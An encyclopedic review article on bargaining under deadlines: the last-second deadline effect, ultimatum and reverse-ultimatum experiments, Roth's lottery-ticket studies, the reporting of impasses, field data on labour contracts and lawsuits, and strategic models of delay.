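# Time pressure and deadlines in human bargaining: concessions, impasse and the comparison with language models

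## How bargaining under a deadline is studied

Bargaining under a deadline is negotiation in which the parties must agree by a fixed time or go without a deal. A union and an employer face a deadline when a labour contract expires, and the two sides of a lawsuit face one when the trial opens. Economists and psychologists have studied such bargaining in the laboratory since the 1960s. In the simplest version, two strangers at separate computers have until an on-screen clock runs out to agree on how to divide a sum of money. If they agree, each takes home the agreed share; otherwise, both usually get nothing. Agreements tend to bunch just before the deadline, which researchers call the deadline effect. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether a shorter time limit makes agreement more or less likely. Some researchers now give similar tasks to language models, the AI systems behind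 chatbots, and the human results are the obvious comparison.

### Deadlines and time costs

A deadline is a fixed moment after which no agreement is possible and both sides get their no-deal payoffs. A time cost is a loss that grows with every minute or round of bargaining, whether or not there is a deadline. Time pressure is broader and covers any condition that makes time scarce or costly for a negotiator.

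Suppose Ann and Ben have ten minutes to agree on how to divide 100 dollars. The amount stays the same until time runs out, so Ann can ask for 70 dollars and wait almost ten minutes for Ben to give way without losing any money. If they reach the deadline without a deal, they both get nothing. Suppose instead that they have no deadline, but each pays 1 dollar for every minute they talk. Waiting now costs the same every minute. If Ann hopes to gain 5 dollars by waiting, she comes out ahead only if Ben gives in within five minutes. After ten minutes without a deal, they have lost 20 dollars between them but can still divide the 100.

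A deadline that only one side has still binds both. If Ben has a train to catch in ten minutes, Ann also has ten minutes to reach a deal with him. In Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a professor at the Spanish business school describes selling a flat to a buyer whose mortgage offer was about to expire. When it expired, the buyer would lose the cheap loan and the seller could lose a keen buyer. The professor likens a time cost to a taxi meter. This cost can be higher for one side. If Ann pays 1 dollar a minute and Ben pays 3, Ann can better afford to wait. Some experiments and most formal models use a turn limit, counted in offers, instead of a wall-clock limit.

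### What the bargainers have and what they may do

A negotiator's outside option is what they get without a deal. The best one available is called the BATNA, for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. In many deadline experiments, the outside option is zero for both sides. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben are splitting 100 dollars, and that Ann could earn 20 dollars elsewhere and Ben 10. Neither should accept less than that, so the deals that suit both give Ann between 20 and 90 dollars. Negotiation researchers call this range the bargaining zone. In *Negotiation Impasses*, a review of research on failed negotiations, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) point out that many laboratory exercises have far wider zones than real purchases do. The zones are 72 to 100 percent in popular role-plays and around 5 percent for cars. A wide zone makes agreement easier, regardless of how much time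 is left.

In distributive negotiation, the parties divide a fixed sum, so a dollar more for Ann is a dollar less for Ben. Integrative negotiation covers several issues on which trades can make both sides better off. Suppose Ann and Ben are negotiating a salary and a starting date. Getting her way is worth 80 points to Ann on salary and 20 on the date, and for Ben the values are reversed. Splitting both issues evenly gives each of them 50 points, but letting each win the issue they care about more gives each of them 80. They have to talk to find that trade, so a short time limit can make them miss it, which can't happen when there is only a sum to split.

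Experiments also differ in who may make an offer and when. In structured bargaining the experimenter fixes the order and number of offers, while in unstructured bargaining either side may make an offer at any time. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, argue for unstructured bargaining because people outside the laboratory seldom follow a strict protocol, and because theoretical predictions about structured games depend heavily on which protocol the theorist picks. Unstructured bargaining also leaves a record of every offer and its timing. Researchers first saw the deadline effect in data of this kind, without a theory that predicted it.

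### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is the most structured form of bargaining, with one offer and one reply. Any negotiation becomes an ultimatum game once there is time for only one more offer. A proposer divides a sum *p* into a share *x* for the proposer and a share *y* for the responder, with *x* + *y* = *p*. They receive these shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder refuses.

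Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back. Suppose Ann proposes how to split 100 dollars in whole-dollar steps, Ben responds, and each cares only about their own money. Ben moves last and gets nothing if he refuses, so he accepts any offer of 1 dollar or more. Ann can predict this, so she offers 1 dollar and keeps 99.

Ben might try to get a better offer by announcing that he will refuse anything under 50 dollars. If Ann believed him, 50 would be her best offer, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone. But once Ann has offered 1 dollar, carrying out the threat would cost Ben that dollar. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires each player's choice to be best at every point of the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

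Werner Güth and two students published the first ultimatum bargaining experiment in 1982, and *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) surveys what followed. Proposers offer 40 to 50 percent on average, and an equal split is the most common offer. Acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. Because responders often refuse low offers, a proposer earns most by offering about 40 or 50 percent. What players consider a decent offer also depends on how they got their roles. When experimenters auctioned the roles, and the proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, equal splits nearly disappeared and responders got about a third.

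A responder who refuses 15 dollars out of 100 gives up 15 dollars to deny the proposer 85. Because responders may do this, a last-second ultimatum before a deadline is less effective and riskier than backward induction suggests.

### Why theory predicts immediate agreement

John Nash's 1950 bargaining model does not include time. Two bargainers face a set of possible agreements and a fixed outcome if they fail to agree. Nash showed that a few conditions lead to a single agreement, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If Ann and Ben are dividing 100 dollars, have nothing to fall back on, and value each extra dollar as much as the last, they get 50 dollars each. If Ann's outside option is 20 dollars and Ben's is 10, Ann gets 55 and Ben gets 45, so each gains 35. One of Nash's conditions is that the bargainers leave no joint gain unclaimed, so the model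 rules out impasse by assumption when a deal would help both.

In Ingolf Ståhl's 1972 model, the players take turns making offers for a limited number of rounds. Suppose there are two rounds, and the 100 dollars shrink to 25 if Ben rejects Ann's first offer. The second round is an ultimatum game in which Ben would make the offer and keep 24 of the 25 dollars. Ann therefore offers him 25 dollars in the first round and keeps 75, and Ben accepts. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) remark in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* that the deadline in Ståhl's game shapes the offer even though the players never reach it.

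Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) removed the last round, so the players can alternate offers for as long as they like, but delay leaves them worse off. Suppose they are dividing 100 dollars, each round of delay cuts the value of any deal by 10 percent, and the proposer's share is *s* dollars. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *s* then, which is worth 0.9*s* now, so the proposer must offer 0.9*s*. Since *s* + 0.9*s* = 100, the proposer gets about 52.60 dollars and the responder about 47.40. In general, if a round of delay leaves a fraction *d* of the value, the proposer gets 1/(1 + *d*) of the whole. The responder gains nothing by refusing and the proposer loses by waiting, so they settle on the first offer.

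Rubinstein also solved the case where delay costs each player a fixed amount per round, like Ann's and Ben's dollar a minute. If the player with the lower cost makes the first offer, that player gets the entire sum. Each pair of refusals would cost the other player more, so the player with the lower cost can demand a little extra. Without a last round, that demand keeps growing until it reaches 100 dollars. People probably wouldn't divide money this way, since Güth and Kocher report that in alternating-offer experiments generally, where delay usually shrinks the sum, backward induction from pure self-interest hardly ever matches what people do.

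Immediate agreement depends on delay being costly. Under a pure deadline it is not, so backward induction can determine the terms of a deal without determining when it is made. Ann and Ben lose nothing by settling in the tenth minute. One of them might even gain by waiting. As Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) explain in *Bargaining under a deadline*, whoever makes the last possible offer can hope to turn it into an ultimatum. Still, people settle surprisingly close to the deadline, given that one slow reply can lose them the whole sum. They do so even when waiting is expensive. Gneezy and colleagues cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

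Impasse is even harder to reconcile with these models. Camerer and colleagues observe that after almost every strike, the two sides sign a contract they could have signed earlier, before the lost profits and legal bills. Bargainers also fail to agree in the laboratory, where the stakes are plain. In experiments that Alvin Roth and others ran around 1980, bargainers divided points that were worth more money to one of them than to the other. Theory predicted no impasses, but 10 to 20 percent of the negotiations ended in one.

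Camerer and colleagues trace many of those failures to rival focal points, meaning divisions that stand out and so help people coordinate. If a point is worth 1 dollar to Ann and 3 dollars to Ben, an equal split of 100 points gives her 50 dollars and him 150. Equal money requires 75 points for Ann and 25 for Ben. Ben can argue that equal points are fair, and Ann that equal money is.

### When, whether and on what terms

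An experiment with a deadline can show when people agree, whether they agree, and on what terms. Results on timing have been the most consistent since Roth and colleagues published their deadline experiments in 1988. Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes agreement more likely. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) pooled earlier studies in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* and found that high time pressure did, while several other experiments found the opposite. Researchers measure the terms by final shares or by concessions. A concession is the amount by which a bargainer lowers their own demand, usually measured from first demand to final agreement. If Ann first demands 70 dollars and settles for 55, her concession is 15.

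Final shares, the time of agreement and concessions measured in this way are all conditional on agreement, meaning that researchers compute them only for pairs that reached a deal and leave out those that ended in impasse. Leaving those pairs out does little harm when nearly everyone agrees, but it can mislead badly when many pairs fail to reach a deal.

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 pairs bargain under a long time limit and another 100 under a short one. Each pair must agree on how to divide 100 dollars or get nothing. In each group, half the pairs start close together, with first demands that add up to 110 dollars, so each person has to give up 5 dollars. The other half start far apart, with demands that add up to 150 dollars, so each person has to give up 25. With the long limit, every pair agrees. With the short limit, all 50 of the close pairs agree but only 10 of the distant ones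 do. In each group, 30 pairs settle in the last five seconds.

| Invented results | Long limit | Short limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agree | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Average earnings per person, agreeing pairs only | $50 | $50 |
| Average earnings per person, all pairs | $50 | $30 |
| Average concession, agreeing pairs only | $15 | $8.33 |
| Last-five-second deals, as a share of agreements | 30% | 50% |
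| Last-five-second deals, as a share of all pairs | 30% | 30% |

The short limit cost 4,000 dollars in total, but this loss doesn't appear in the figures for agreeing pairs. Someone who read only those figures would also wrongly conclude that the limit made people stubborn and drove them to the last seconds. The average concession fell because most of the pairs who had a lot to concede were left out of the average when they reached no deal, and last-second deals were no more common than before. With other numbers, the distortion can run in other directions. A reader therefore needs the impasse rate in each group to interpret the remaining figures.

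Schweinsberg and colleagues coded 1,015 negotiation studies and found that 58 percent did not mention impasses in their results. Another 98 studies left impasses out of the analysis. They recommend that researchers count impasses in each experimental condition and, where theory allows a prediction, test whether the treatment changes that count. They also recommend reporting outcomes both with and without impasses, valuing each impasse at the outside option stated in the instructions. They advise against inventing a value if the instructions state none. Deadline experiments in which participants are told they earn nothing without an agreement do state one, so their outcomes can be averaged over all pairs.

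Impasse rates also depend on how the task is worded. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a study of American and Taiwanese negotiators in which 29 percent of negotiations failed. In a second, otherwise nearly identical study, the experimenters told participants that the goal was to negotiate an agreement and gave a minimum number of points for it. One negotiation in 87 failed. Outside the laboratory, 55 percent of 25 million eBay negotiations ended without a deal. An impasse rate from a single experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often people fail to agree in general. Comparing impasse rates under two time limits, with the same instructions, gives better evidence about the effect of time pressure.

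### Wanted, forced and unwanted impasses

An impasse is not always a mistake. Schweinsberg and colleagues call it wanted if both negotiators see a benefit in having no deal, forced if only one does, and unwanted if neither does. They asked people about their most recent negotiation that had ended without agreement, and their answers indicated that 17 percent of these impasses were wanted, 39 percent forced and 44 percent unwanted. These figures rely on recollection, and people may misjudge the other side's aims.

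The review lists outside time pressure mainly among the causes of wanted impasses, because tired or hurried negotiators may prefer to stop and resume later, or to look for another partner. This reasoning fits business negotiations better than laboratory ones, where negotiators can do neither after the deadline. When an impasse pays zero, two people who care only about money cannot both want one. Ben can still force an impasse by refusing an offer he finds insulting, as responders do in the ultimatum game, or he and Ann can run out of time while each waits for the other to move.

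The way offers are delivered can by itself greatly change how often negotiations fail. In a 1996 experiment by Ghosh, described by Schweinsberg and colleagues, negotiators sent offers through a computer, and each offer arrived either at once or after a 45-second delay. The delay raised the impasse rate from 14 percent to 46 percent. Many of the additional impasses were probably unwanted, though the slow replies may also have annoyed some people into walking away. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from the impasse rate alone. They also need the record of offers and messages, or the bargainers' own accounts.

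## Agreements in the last seconds of bargaining

The best-known laboratory evidence for the deadline effect comes from *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by the economists Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker and the psychologist Keith Murnighan. About half of the agreements in their experiments came in the last 30 seconds before the deadline. The experiments used a bargaining method that Roth and other colleagues had developed in the late 1970s to test theories about the terms of a deal. Those theories predicted little about when a deal would be reached.

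### Lottery tickets in place of money

Two bargainers divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a cash prize, and the prize was often different for each bargainer. Suppose Ann's prize is 20 dollars and Ben's is 5. If they agree on 70 tickets for Ann and 30 for Ben, Ann has a 70 percent chance of winning 20 dollars and Ben has a 30 percent chance of winning 5. If they don't agree before time runs out, neither gets any tickets.

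Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains why the experimenters did not simply use money. Nash's theory and others like it predict the division from each player's willingness to take risks, with the more risk-averse player getting less. Experimenters can't observe risk aversion, so if two people split a sum 60 to 40, a defender of the theory can always reply that the one who got 40 was more risk-averse.

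Dividing lottery tickets instead of money removes this difficulty. Suppose Ann would be as happy with 10 dollars for certain as with a 70 percent chance of 20. Her caution matters when she and Ben divide money, because she could get an amount in between, such as 10 dollars. When they divide tickets, she wins either 20 dollars or nothing, so only her chance of winning matters. If winning the prize counts as 1 and winning nothing as 0, a share *p* of the tickets is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* to her. By the same calculation, Ben's share is worth 1 − *p* to him, with his prize of 5 dollars counting as 1. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two players' gains, here *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The theory therefore predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prize.

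The calculation assumes that people weigh chances consistently, but psychologists have found many cases where they don't. Roth answers that virtually all of those cases involve trade-offs among three or more certain outcomes, while a player in this game has only two possible outcomes.

Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013) quote Roth's description of the procedure. Each player sat at a computer terminal out of sight of the others and could send text messages or numerical proposals at any time. The messages passed through a monitor's terminal, and players could not reveal who they were, for example by describing their clothes. A player accepted a proposal by sending back the same numbers. A clock on the screen counted off the time, and if the players had not agreed on the numbers when it ran out, the game ended in impasse.

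### What each side knew about the other's prize

In the first of these experiments, which Roth and Michael Malouf published in 1979, some players knew both prizes and others knew only their own. Players who knew only their own prize nearly always agreed on 50 tickets each, as the theory predicted. So did players who knew that their prizes were equal. But when both players knew that the prizes were unequal, agreements clustered around two focal points, equal tickets and equal expected winnings. With prizes of 20 and 5 dollars, equal expected winnings require 20 tickets for the player with the larger prize and 80 for the other, which gives each an expected 4 dollars.

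Roth at first suspected that knowing the prizes mattered because it gave the players more to say, and so more strategies. He and his colleagues tested this in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips, which each player could later exchange privately for money. Some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. They could make the same arguments about chips that earlier players had made about dollars, but they still settled close to 50 tickets each. People seemed to consider a claim to equal dollars fair, but not a claim to equal chips.

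In a 1982 experiment, Roth and Murnighan tested whose knowledge of the prizes mattered. One player always had a 20-dollar prize and the other a 5-dollar prize. They varied who knew both prizes (neither player, only the 20-dollar player, only the 5-dollar player, or both) and whether the players knew what the other had been told, which made eight conditions. The terms depended on whether the 5-dollar player knew both prizes. If so, some pairs settled near 20 and 80 tickets, and if not, agreements gathered around 50 each. When only the 20-dollar players knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own. Crawford notes that many of the 5-dollar players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for half the tickets.

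The knowledge conditions also affected how often bargaining failed. According to Crawford, impasse rates in the three experiments ranged from 8 to 33 percent. The highest rate came when the 5-dollar player knew both prizes, the 20-dollar player knew only their own, and the 5-dollar player didn't know this. If Ben truthfully writes that his prize is only 5 dollars and Ann honestly replies that she doesn't believe him, Ben can't tell whether she means it or is just bargaining.

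Roth found that 5-dollar players who knew both prizes got better terms when they agreed, but their games ended without agreement more often when the players were unsure what the other knew. The two effects cancelled out. Suppose a player who doesn't know both prizes gets 50 tickets in 90 percent of games, and one who does gets 60 tickets in 75 percent. Both average 45 tickets a game, but counting only the games that end in agreement would make knowing both prizes look like a 10-ticket advantage.

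Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker then studied attitudes to risk, whose influence the tickets had removed. They measured how cautious players were by offering them choices such as $5 for certain or a lottery paying either $16 or $4. Cautious players then bargained with bolder ones in games with three possible payoffs, where caution could again affect the agreement. It shifted the terms in the direction the theory predicted, but Roth reports that at these modest stakes the effect was smaller than some of the focal-point effects in the earlier experiments, which the theory did not predict.

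### Why two fair divisions can produce an impasse

Crawford uses the demand game, which Nash proposed in 1953, to describe these negotiations. Each player names a number of tickets. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. Real bargainers talk for some time before they reach their final positions. But Crawford argues that if they lose nothing by waiting, the outcome depends on the lowest share that each will accept by the deadline.

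Almost any division can be an equilibrium of this game. If Ann demands 80 tickets and Ben 20, Ben can't gain by asking for more, since both would then get nothing, and asking for less would only leave him with fewer tickets. The same is true if both demand 50. Thomas Schelling, an economist whom Crawford quotes, wrote that the outcome must be "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat". Rival focal points make such a point harder to find.

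Roth used this idea to explain the impasses. Suppose Ann, with the 20-dollar prize, either insists on 50 tickets or gives way and asks for 20. Ben, with the 5-dollar prize, either insists on 80 or gives way and asks for 50. Their demands exceed 100 only if both insist. Giving way guarantees Ann 20 tickets, and insisting gets her the same number on average if Ben gives way 40 percent of the time. Giving way guarantees Ben 50 tickets, and insisting gets him the same number on average if Ann gives way 62.5 percent of the time. In the equilibrium where neither prefers one choice to the other, Ben therefore insists in 60 percent of games and Ann in 37.5 percent, so both insist and get nothing in 22.5 percent.

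Crawford reports that impasse rates calculated from Roth's model came close to those in the early experiments, although a later and more comprehensive experiment gave the model less support. Like backward induction, the model does not predict when bargainers will agree if they lose nothing by waiting.

### The last thirty seconds

The researchers later recalled that about half of all agreements came in the last 30 seconds, over half of those in the last 5 seconds, and over half of those in the last second. By that account, more than a quarter of all agreements came in the last 5 seconds and more than an eighth in the last second.

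These shares count only the pairs that reached agreement. To see how close to failure the late pairs came, suppose that 100 pairs have ten minutes each and 20 end in impasse, a rate well within the range of the earlier experiments. Suppose also that each "over half" is exactly half, which understates how many agreements come at the end. The 80 agreements would then be spread over the ten minutes as follows.

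| Time left on the clock | Pairs without a deal when the period begins | Pairs that agree in the period | Agreements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 minutes to 30 seconds | 100 | 40 | 0.07 |
| From 30 seconds to 5 seconds | 60 | 20 | 0.8 |
| From 5 seconds to 1 second | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Last second | 30 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, agreements arrive more than a hundred times as fast in the last second as they did before the last half-minute. But 30 pairs enter that second without a deal, and only 10 of them get one. With an impasse rate of 8 percent across all pairs, about six in ten of those still bargaining in the last second would agree in time, compared with about two in ten if the rate were 33 percent. In either case, pairs still bargaining at that point run a large risk of losing the whole prize.

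Some of the failures may have been accidents. Players accepted by sending back identical numbers, so one who decided to accept with two seconds left could still be too late. The recorded time of an agreement was also the time of this matching proposal, which could come some time after the pair had in effect settled. For example, two players might agree in their messages on 50 tickets each and leave the formal step until later. The message records could show how common this was.

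### Changing the terms without changing the timing

The experiments' other main result was that agreements still came late in conditions that changed the outcome in other ways. Gneezy and colleagues, including Roth, later wrote that, in the 1988 findings, the concentration of agreements near the end was far more robust to changes in the bargaining than other aspects of the outcome were. Telling one player about the other's prize, for example, could move a typical deal from 50 tickets towards 20 or 80, and the same kind of change could raise the impasse rate.

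This makes it hard to explain late agreement mainly by disagreement about what is fair. If people settled late because one wanted equal tickets and the other equal money, pairs with only one obvious division should have settled much earlier. The stable timing suggests a cause that the conditions shared. In all of them, players had a fixed deadline, could wait for it without penalty, and could still hope that the other player would give way.

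People may wait because they hope to make a last-second ultimatum, but Gneezy and colleagues note that delay can have several causes. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) proposes a new one. In its model, a bargainer who has lost track of time may rationally reject a final offer. That explanation fits a lawsuit or a long negotiation better than Roth's experiments, where a clock on the screen counted off the time.

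### Bargaining without constituents

Many negotiators bargain for other people, and they may settle late partly to convince these constituents that they got as much as they could. A union leader who signs a new contract two weeks before the old one expires may face members who think a tougher leader would have got more. If the leader signs the same contract at midnight on the last day, after a long public struggle, the members have less reason to suspect that there was more to win. A lawyer may have a similar reason to avoid settling too soon for a client.

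Roth's players bargained for their own prizes and had no constituents who might question an early concession. They also could not tell their opponents who they were, so they had little chance to build a reputation as tough bargainers. Half of their agreements still came in the last 30 seconds. The wish to satisfy constituents therefore can't be necessary for the deadline effect.

Roth's design shows only that late agreement occurs even without an audience. Having to answer to constituents could still add to the effect. To measure how much, an experimenter would have to compare people who bargain for themselves with people who must answer to others, as experiments on accountability do.

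The design also ruled out several other common explanations for late agreements. Lawyers often learn more about the evidence as a trial approaches, which can make a deal that once looked poor look generous. Players in the laboratory could exchange messages about their prizes, but they received no new evidence from outside. A lawyer with fifty open cases may also not look closely at any of them until the trial is near, whereas each player had only one negotiation to attend to and a few minutes to spend on it.

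### Labour contracts and lawsuits

The laboratory pattern also appears in negotiations with much more at stake. Negotiations over US labour contracts can last for months, but when Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy studied 5,002 of them, they found that 31 percent settled on the deadline, the day the old contract ran out.

The lawsuits that Gneezy and colleagues cite come from Gerald Williams's 1983 study of civil cases in Arizona. Most settled in the last month before trial, and 13 percent of the cases settled on the day of the trial. If settlements had been spread evenly over that month, each day would have had about 2 percent. Settlements therefore bunched at the end of the final month, much as the laboratory agreements bunched within the last half-minute.

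The parties can still settle after a labour contract expires or a trial opens, so neither date is a strict deadline. When a contract expires, the union may call a strike, or its members may keep working under the old terms. Missing the date usually makes further delay more expensive, because a strike costs wages and profits and a trial costs legal fees. A trial also brings the risk of a bad verdict closer. In Roth's experiments, waiting was free until time ran out, after which the bargainers could no longer win the prize. The field evidence suggests that agreements can also bunch before a date when delay becomes sharply more expensive after it, even if the parties could still reach a deal the next day.

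These records also have more than one possible explanation. A lawsuit may settle on the morning of the trial because each side was waiting for the other to give way, because the lawyers had only just finished preparing the case, or because a reluctant client finally saw the courtroom. Cramton and Tracy's negotiators represented large organisations, so their constituents could have affected the timing. The laboratory evidence shows that people settle late even without these pressures, but it can't show how many of the Arizona settlements came late for the same reason.

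Court records also miss disputes that people settle before anyone files a lawsuit. If easy disputes tend to settle this early, a larger share of the recorded cases will be difficult ones, and settlements will seem to come later than they generally do.

The larger problem is that the deadlines were not randomly assigned. An employer and a union choose the expiry date when they sign the previous contract, and each may push for a date that suits it. A shop workers' union, for instance, would gain from a contract that ran out just before Christmas, when a strike would do the most damage. If the two sides settled such contracts unusually often on the last day, the reason might be the threat of a costly strike rather than the effect of the deadline itself. Courts set trial dates with the type of case in mind and often postpone them. Researchers outside the laboratory have to study existing deadlines,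 such as those in labour law, court calendars or, in Nong and Huang's *Bargaining with a Deadline* (2026), professional basketball.

This is a serious weakness for the question of whether a tighter limit causes more impasses. Suppose a court gives simple debt claims three months before trial and medical negligence claims two years. More of the debt claims might settle even if short deadlines don't help people agree, because debt claims are probably easier to settle. The parties mostly disagree about when to pay, not about whose fault an injury was. Comparing debt claims only with each other would help, as long as the court did not also give the clearest of them the earliest dates.

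If a laboratory experiment gives every pair the same amount of time, its results show when pairs agree within that time limit, but not how many more would have agreed with a longer one.

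## Waiting for the deadline as a strategy

A bargainer who makes the last possible offer can turn it into an ultimatum. If Ann and Ben have ten minutes to divide 100 dollars and only Ann can make offers, she should in theory stay silent for almost ten minutes and then offer Ben 1 dollar. This is the strategic explanation of the deadline effect. It doesn't depend on bargainers having constituents or getting new evidence, so it could apply to Roth's players as well as to unions and lawyers.

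But in most bargaining, Ben can make offers too, and he has the same reason to wait. If both aim for the last second, it is unclear who gets to make the ultimatum, and they may run out of time. Two models from 1993 deal with this problem. In one, the bargainers can't fully control when their offers arrive. In the other, refusing an offer limits what a bargainer can accept later.

### When offers take an unpredictable time to arrive

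Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove's *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* models bargaining in which each offer arrives after a random delay. The delay is equally likely to be any length within a fixed range. Players can also hold an offer back on purpose.

As a simplified example, suppose an offer takes between 0 and 10 seconds to arrive, and Ann sends one with 10 seconds left. If it reaches Ben with 8 seconds left, he can refuse it and offer Ann 1 dollar, keeping 99 for himself. His offer has an 80 percent chance of arriving in time, so refusing is worth about 79 dollars to him (0.8 × 99), and he turns down anything less. If Ann's offer arrives with 2 seconds left, refusing is worth only about 20 dollars.

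Ann must choose her offer before she knows how long the message will take. If she offers 20 dollars, Ben accepts only if the offer arrives in the last 2 seconds, so she has about a one in five chance of keeping 80 dollars and earns 16 on average. If she offers 80, he accepts about four times in five, but she keeps only 20 and again averages 16. An offer of 50 succeeds about half the time and earns her 25 dollars on average, the most she can expect. The example leaves out any reply Ann might make to Ben's offer.

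In the equilibrium of the full model, players wait at first, then make offers that the other side refuses, and finally either agree late or miss the deadline. The expected division is close to even, although neither player cares about fairness.

The model therefore reproduces both the late agreements and the impasses in Roth's experiments. His players' messages passed through a monitor's terminal, which probably made it somewhat unpredictable when they arrived. But people who think an equal split is fair would also divide the money evenly, so even splits are weak evidence for the model.

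### When refusing an offer limits what comes next

Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment*, assume that a player who refuses an offer can never accept a worse one. For example, a union leader who has publicly turned down a 4 percent raise would struggle to justify accepting 3 percent to members a week later. Under this assumption, bargainers delay agreement until the deadline if they lose little enough by waiting.

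*Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2002) derives the result for a case where the rule binds only the seller. Suppose Ann is selling something worth 100 dollars to Ben and nothing to her. Ben makes an offer in the first round. If Ann refuses, a coin toss decides which of them makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer in the second.

If Ben has offered nothing in the first round, Ann expects 50 dollars from the second, since she gets 100 if she wins the toss and 0 if she loses. But if she has refused 60 dollars, Ben must offer at least 60 when he wins the toss. Her expected payoff is then 80 dollars, the average of 100 and 60, so refusing is better for her than accepting. The same holds for any offer *x* below 100, because refusing it raises her expected payoff to (100 + *x*)/2, which is more than *x*. If neither of them loses anything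 by waiting, Ben can get an early deal only by giving her everything, so he prefers to offer nothing and wait for the toss.

Ann and Ben agree earlier if delay destroys enough of the value. When a fraction *d* of the value remains in the second round, Ann accepts a first-round offer of *x* dollars only if *x* is at least *d*(100 + *x*)/2, which means at least 100*d*/(2 − *d*). If delay destroys 10 percent of the value, she needs at least 82 dollars or so. Ben would keep about 18 by agreeing but expects 45 from waiting, so he waits. If delay destroys half the value, she accepts about 33 dollars, and Ben settles at once because he keeps about 67 instead of an expected 25. He switches from waiting to settling when the loss reaches about 24 percent.

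The rule doesn't help Ann here. Without it, if delay causes a 10 percent loss, Ben would offer her 45 dollars in the first round and keep 55. With it, they wait and expect 45 each, so 10 dollars are wasted.

Calabuig and colleagues are mainly interested in commitments that a negotiator can partly take back. Suppose Ann can accept less than she has refused, but loses a dollar's worth of reputation for every dollar she comes down. After she refuses 60 dollars, Ben can offer her just over 30 in the last round. She loses almost that much in reputation by accepting, but is still slightly better off than with no deal. Refusing the 60 dollars has gained her almost nothing, so the reason for delay disappears and Ben can settle in the first round for 45. If she could not go below 40 dollars, refusing would benefit her again, and Ben would again prefer to wait if the time cost were small enough.

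Competition can also end the delay. Suppose a second buyer, Cara, values the item at 90 dollars, Ann's commitment is absolute again and delay destroys 10 percent of the value. Cara knows that Ann would sell to Ben in the last round because he can pay more, so she has to buy now and offers the 82 dollars that Ann will accept. Ann earns an extra 37 dollars from her commitment, which gained her nothing when there was only one buyer.

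Roth's players represented only themselves and could change their minds freely, so this model fits unions and lawyers better. But bargainers may not need a binding rule to hold out. In Fanning (2016), *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, some bargainers are obstinate, and rational ones copy their demands, hoping to seem obstinate too. Both types hold out as the deadline approaches, even though they are unsure exactly when it will come.

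People also seem to use commitment less than they could. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let responders commit, before an ultimatum game, to rejecting certain proposals. When only the responder can commit, the responder has the same incentives as the proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game. Responders used this power, but their commitments were less aggressive than proposers' offers.

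### The reverse ultimatum game

An ordinary ultimatum game is a poor test of the strategic explanation, because theory predicts that the proposer takes nearly everything with or without a deadline. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth therefore designed a game in which adding a deadline reverses the predicted outcome.

In their reverse ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens worth 5 cents each. The odd number rules out an equal split. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either offer at least one token more or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. Both shares must stay above zero, so the highest possible offer is 24. The responder can also leave an offer open and wait for a better one.

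Suppose Ann proposes, Ben responds, there is no deadline, and each cares only about their own tokens. If Ann offers 24, Ben accepts, because she can't go higher and refusing would leave him with nothing. If he refuses a lower offer, Ann can end the game and get nothing, or continue and eventually get at least 1 token, so she continues. Ben can therefore refuse every offer until she offers 24, which leaves her with 1 token.

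With a deadline, Ann can wait until there is time for only one offer, which turns the game into an ordinary ultimatum game. She then offers 1 token and keeps 24. A deadline of either one or three minutes therefore lowers the predicted offer from 24 tokens to 1. In practice, Ann only has to wait until refusing has become very risky for the responder.

Gneezy and colleagues ran the game with 96 people, mostly students in Boston, who sat at separate computers and could communicate only through offers and replies. Each person kept the same role for 25 games and played with a randomly chosen partner each time. The condition without a deadline had 24 people, and the three-minute and one-minute conditions had 36 each. Everyone saw a running clock, but without a deadline it had no effect on the game.

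Another 63 people played a version with two responders. The proposer bargained with the first and could switch to the second at any point, but could not go back. This version had either a three-minute limit or no limit.

| Condition | Predicted offer | Average accepted offer | Games without agreement | Proposer's average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 13.34 | 38 of 300 (12.7%) | 10.18 |
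| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.48 | 91 of 450 (20.2%) | 10.79 |
| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.52 | 99 of 450 (22.0%) | 11.29 |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.60 | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 14.30 |
| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 8.45 | 1 of 225 (0.4%) | 16.48 |

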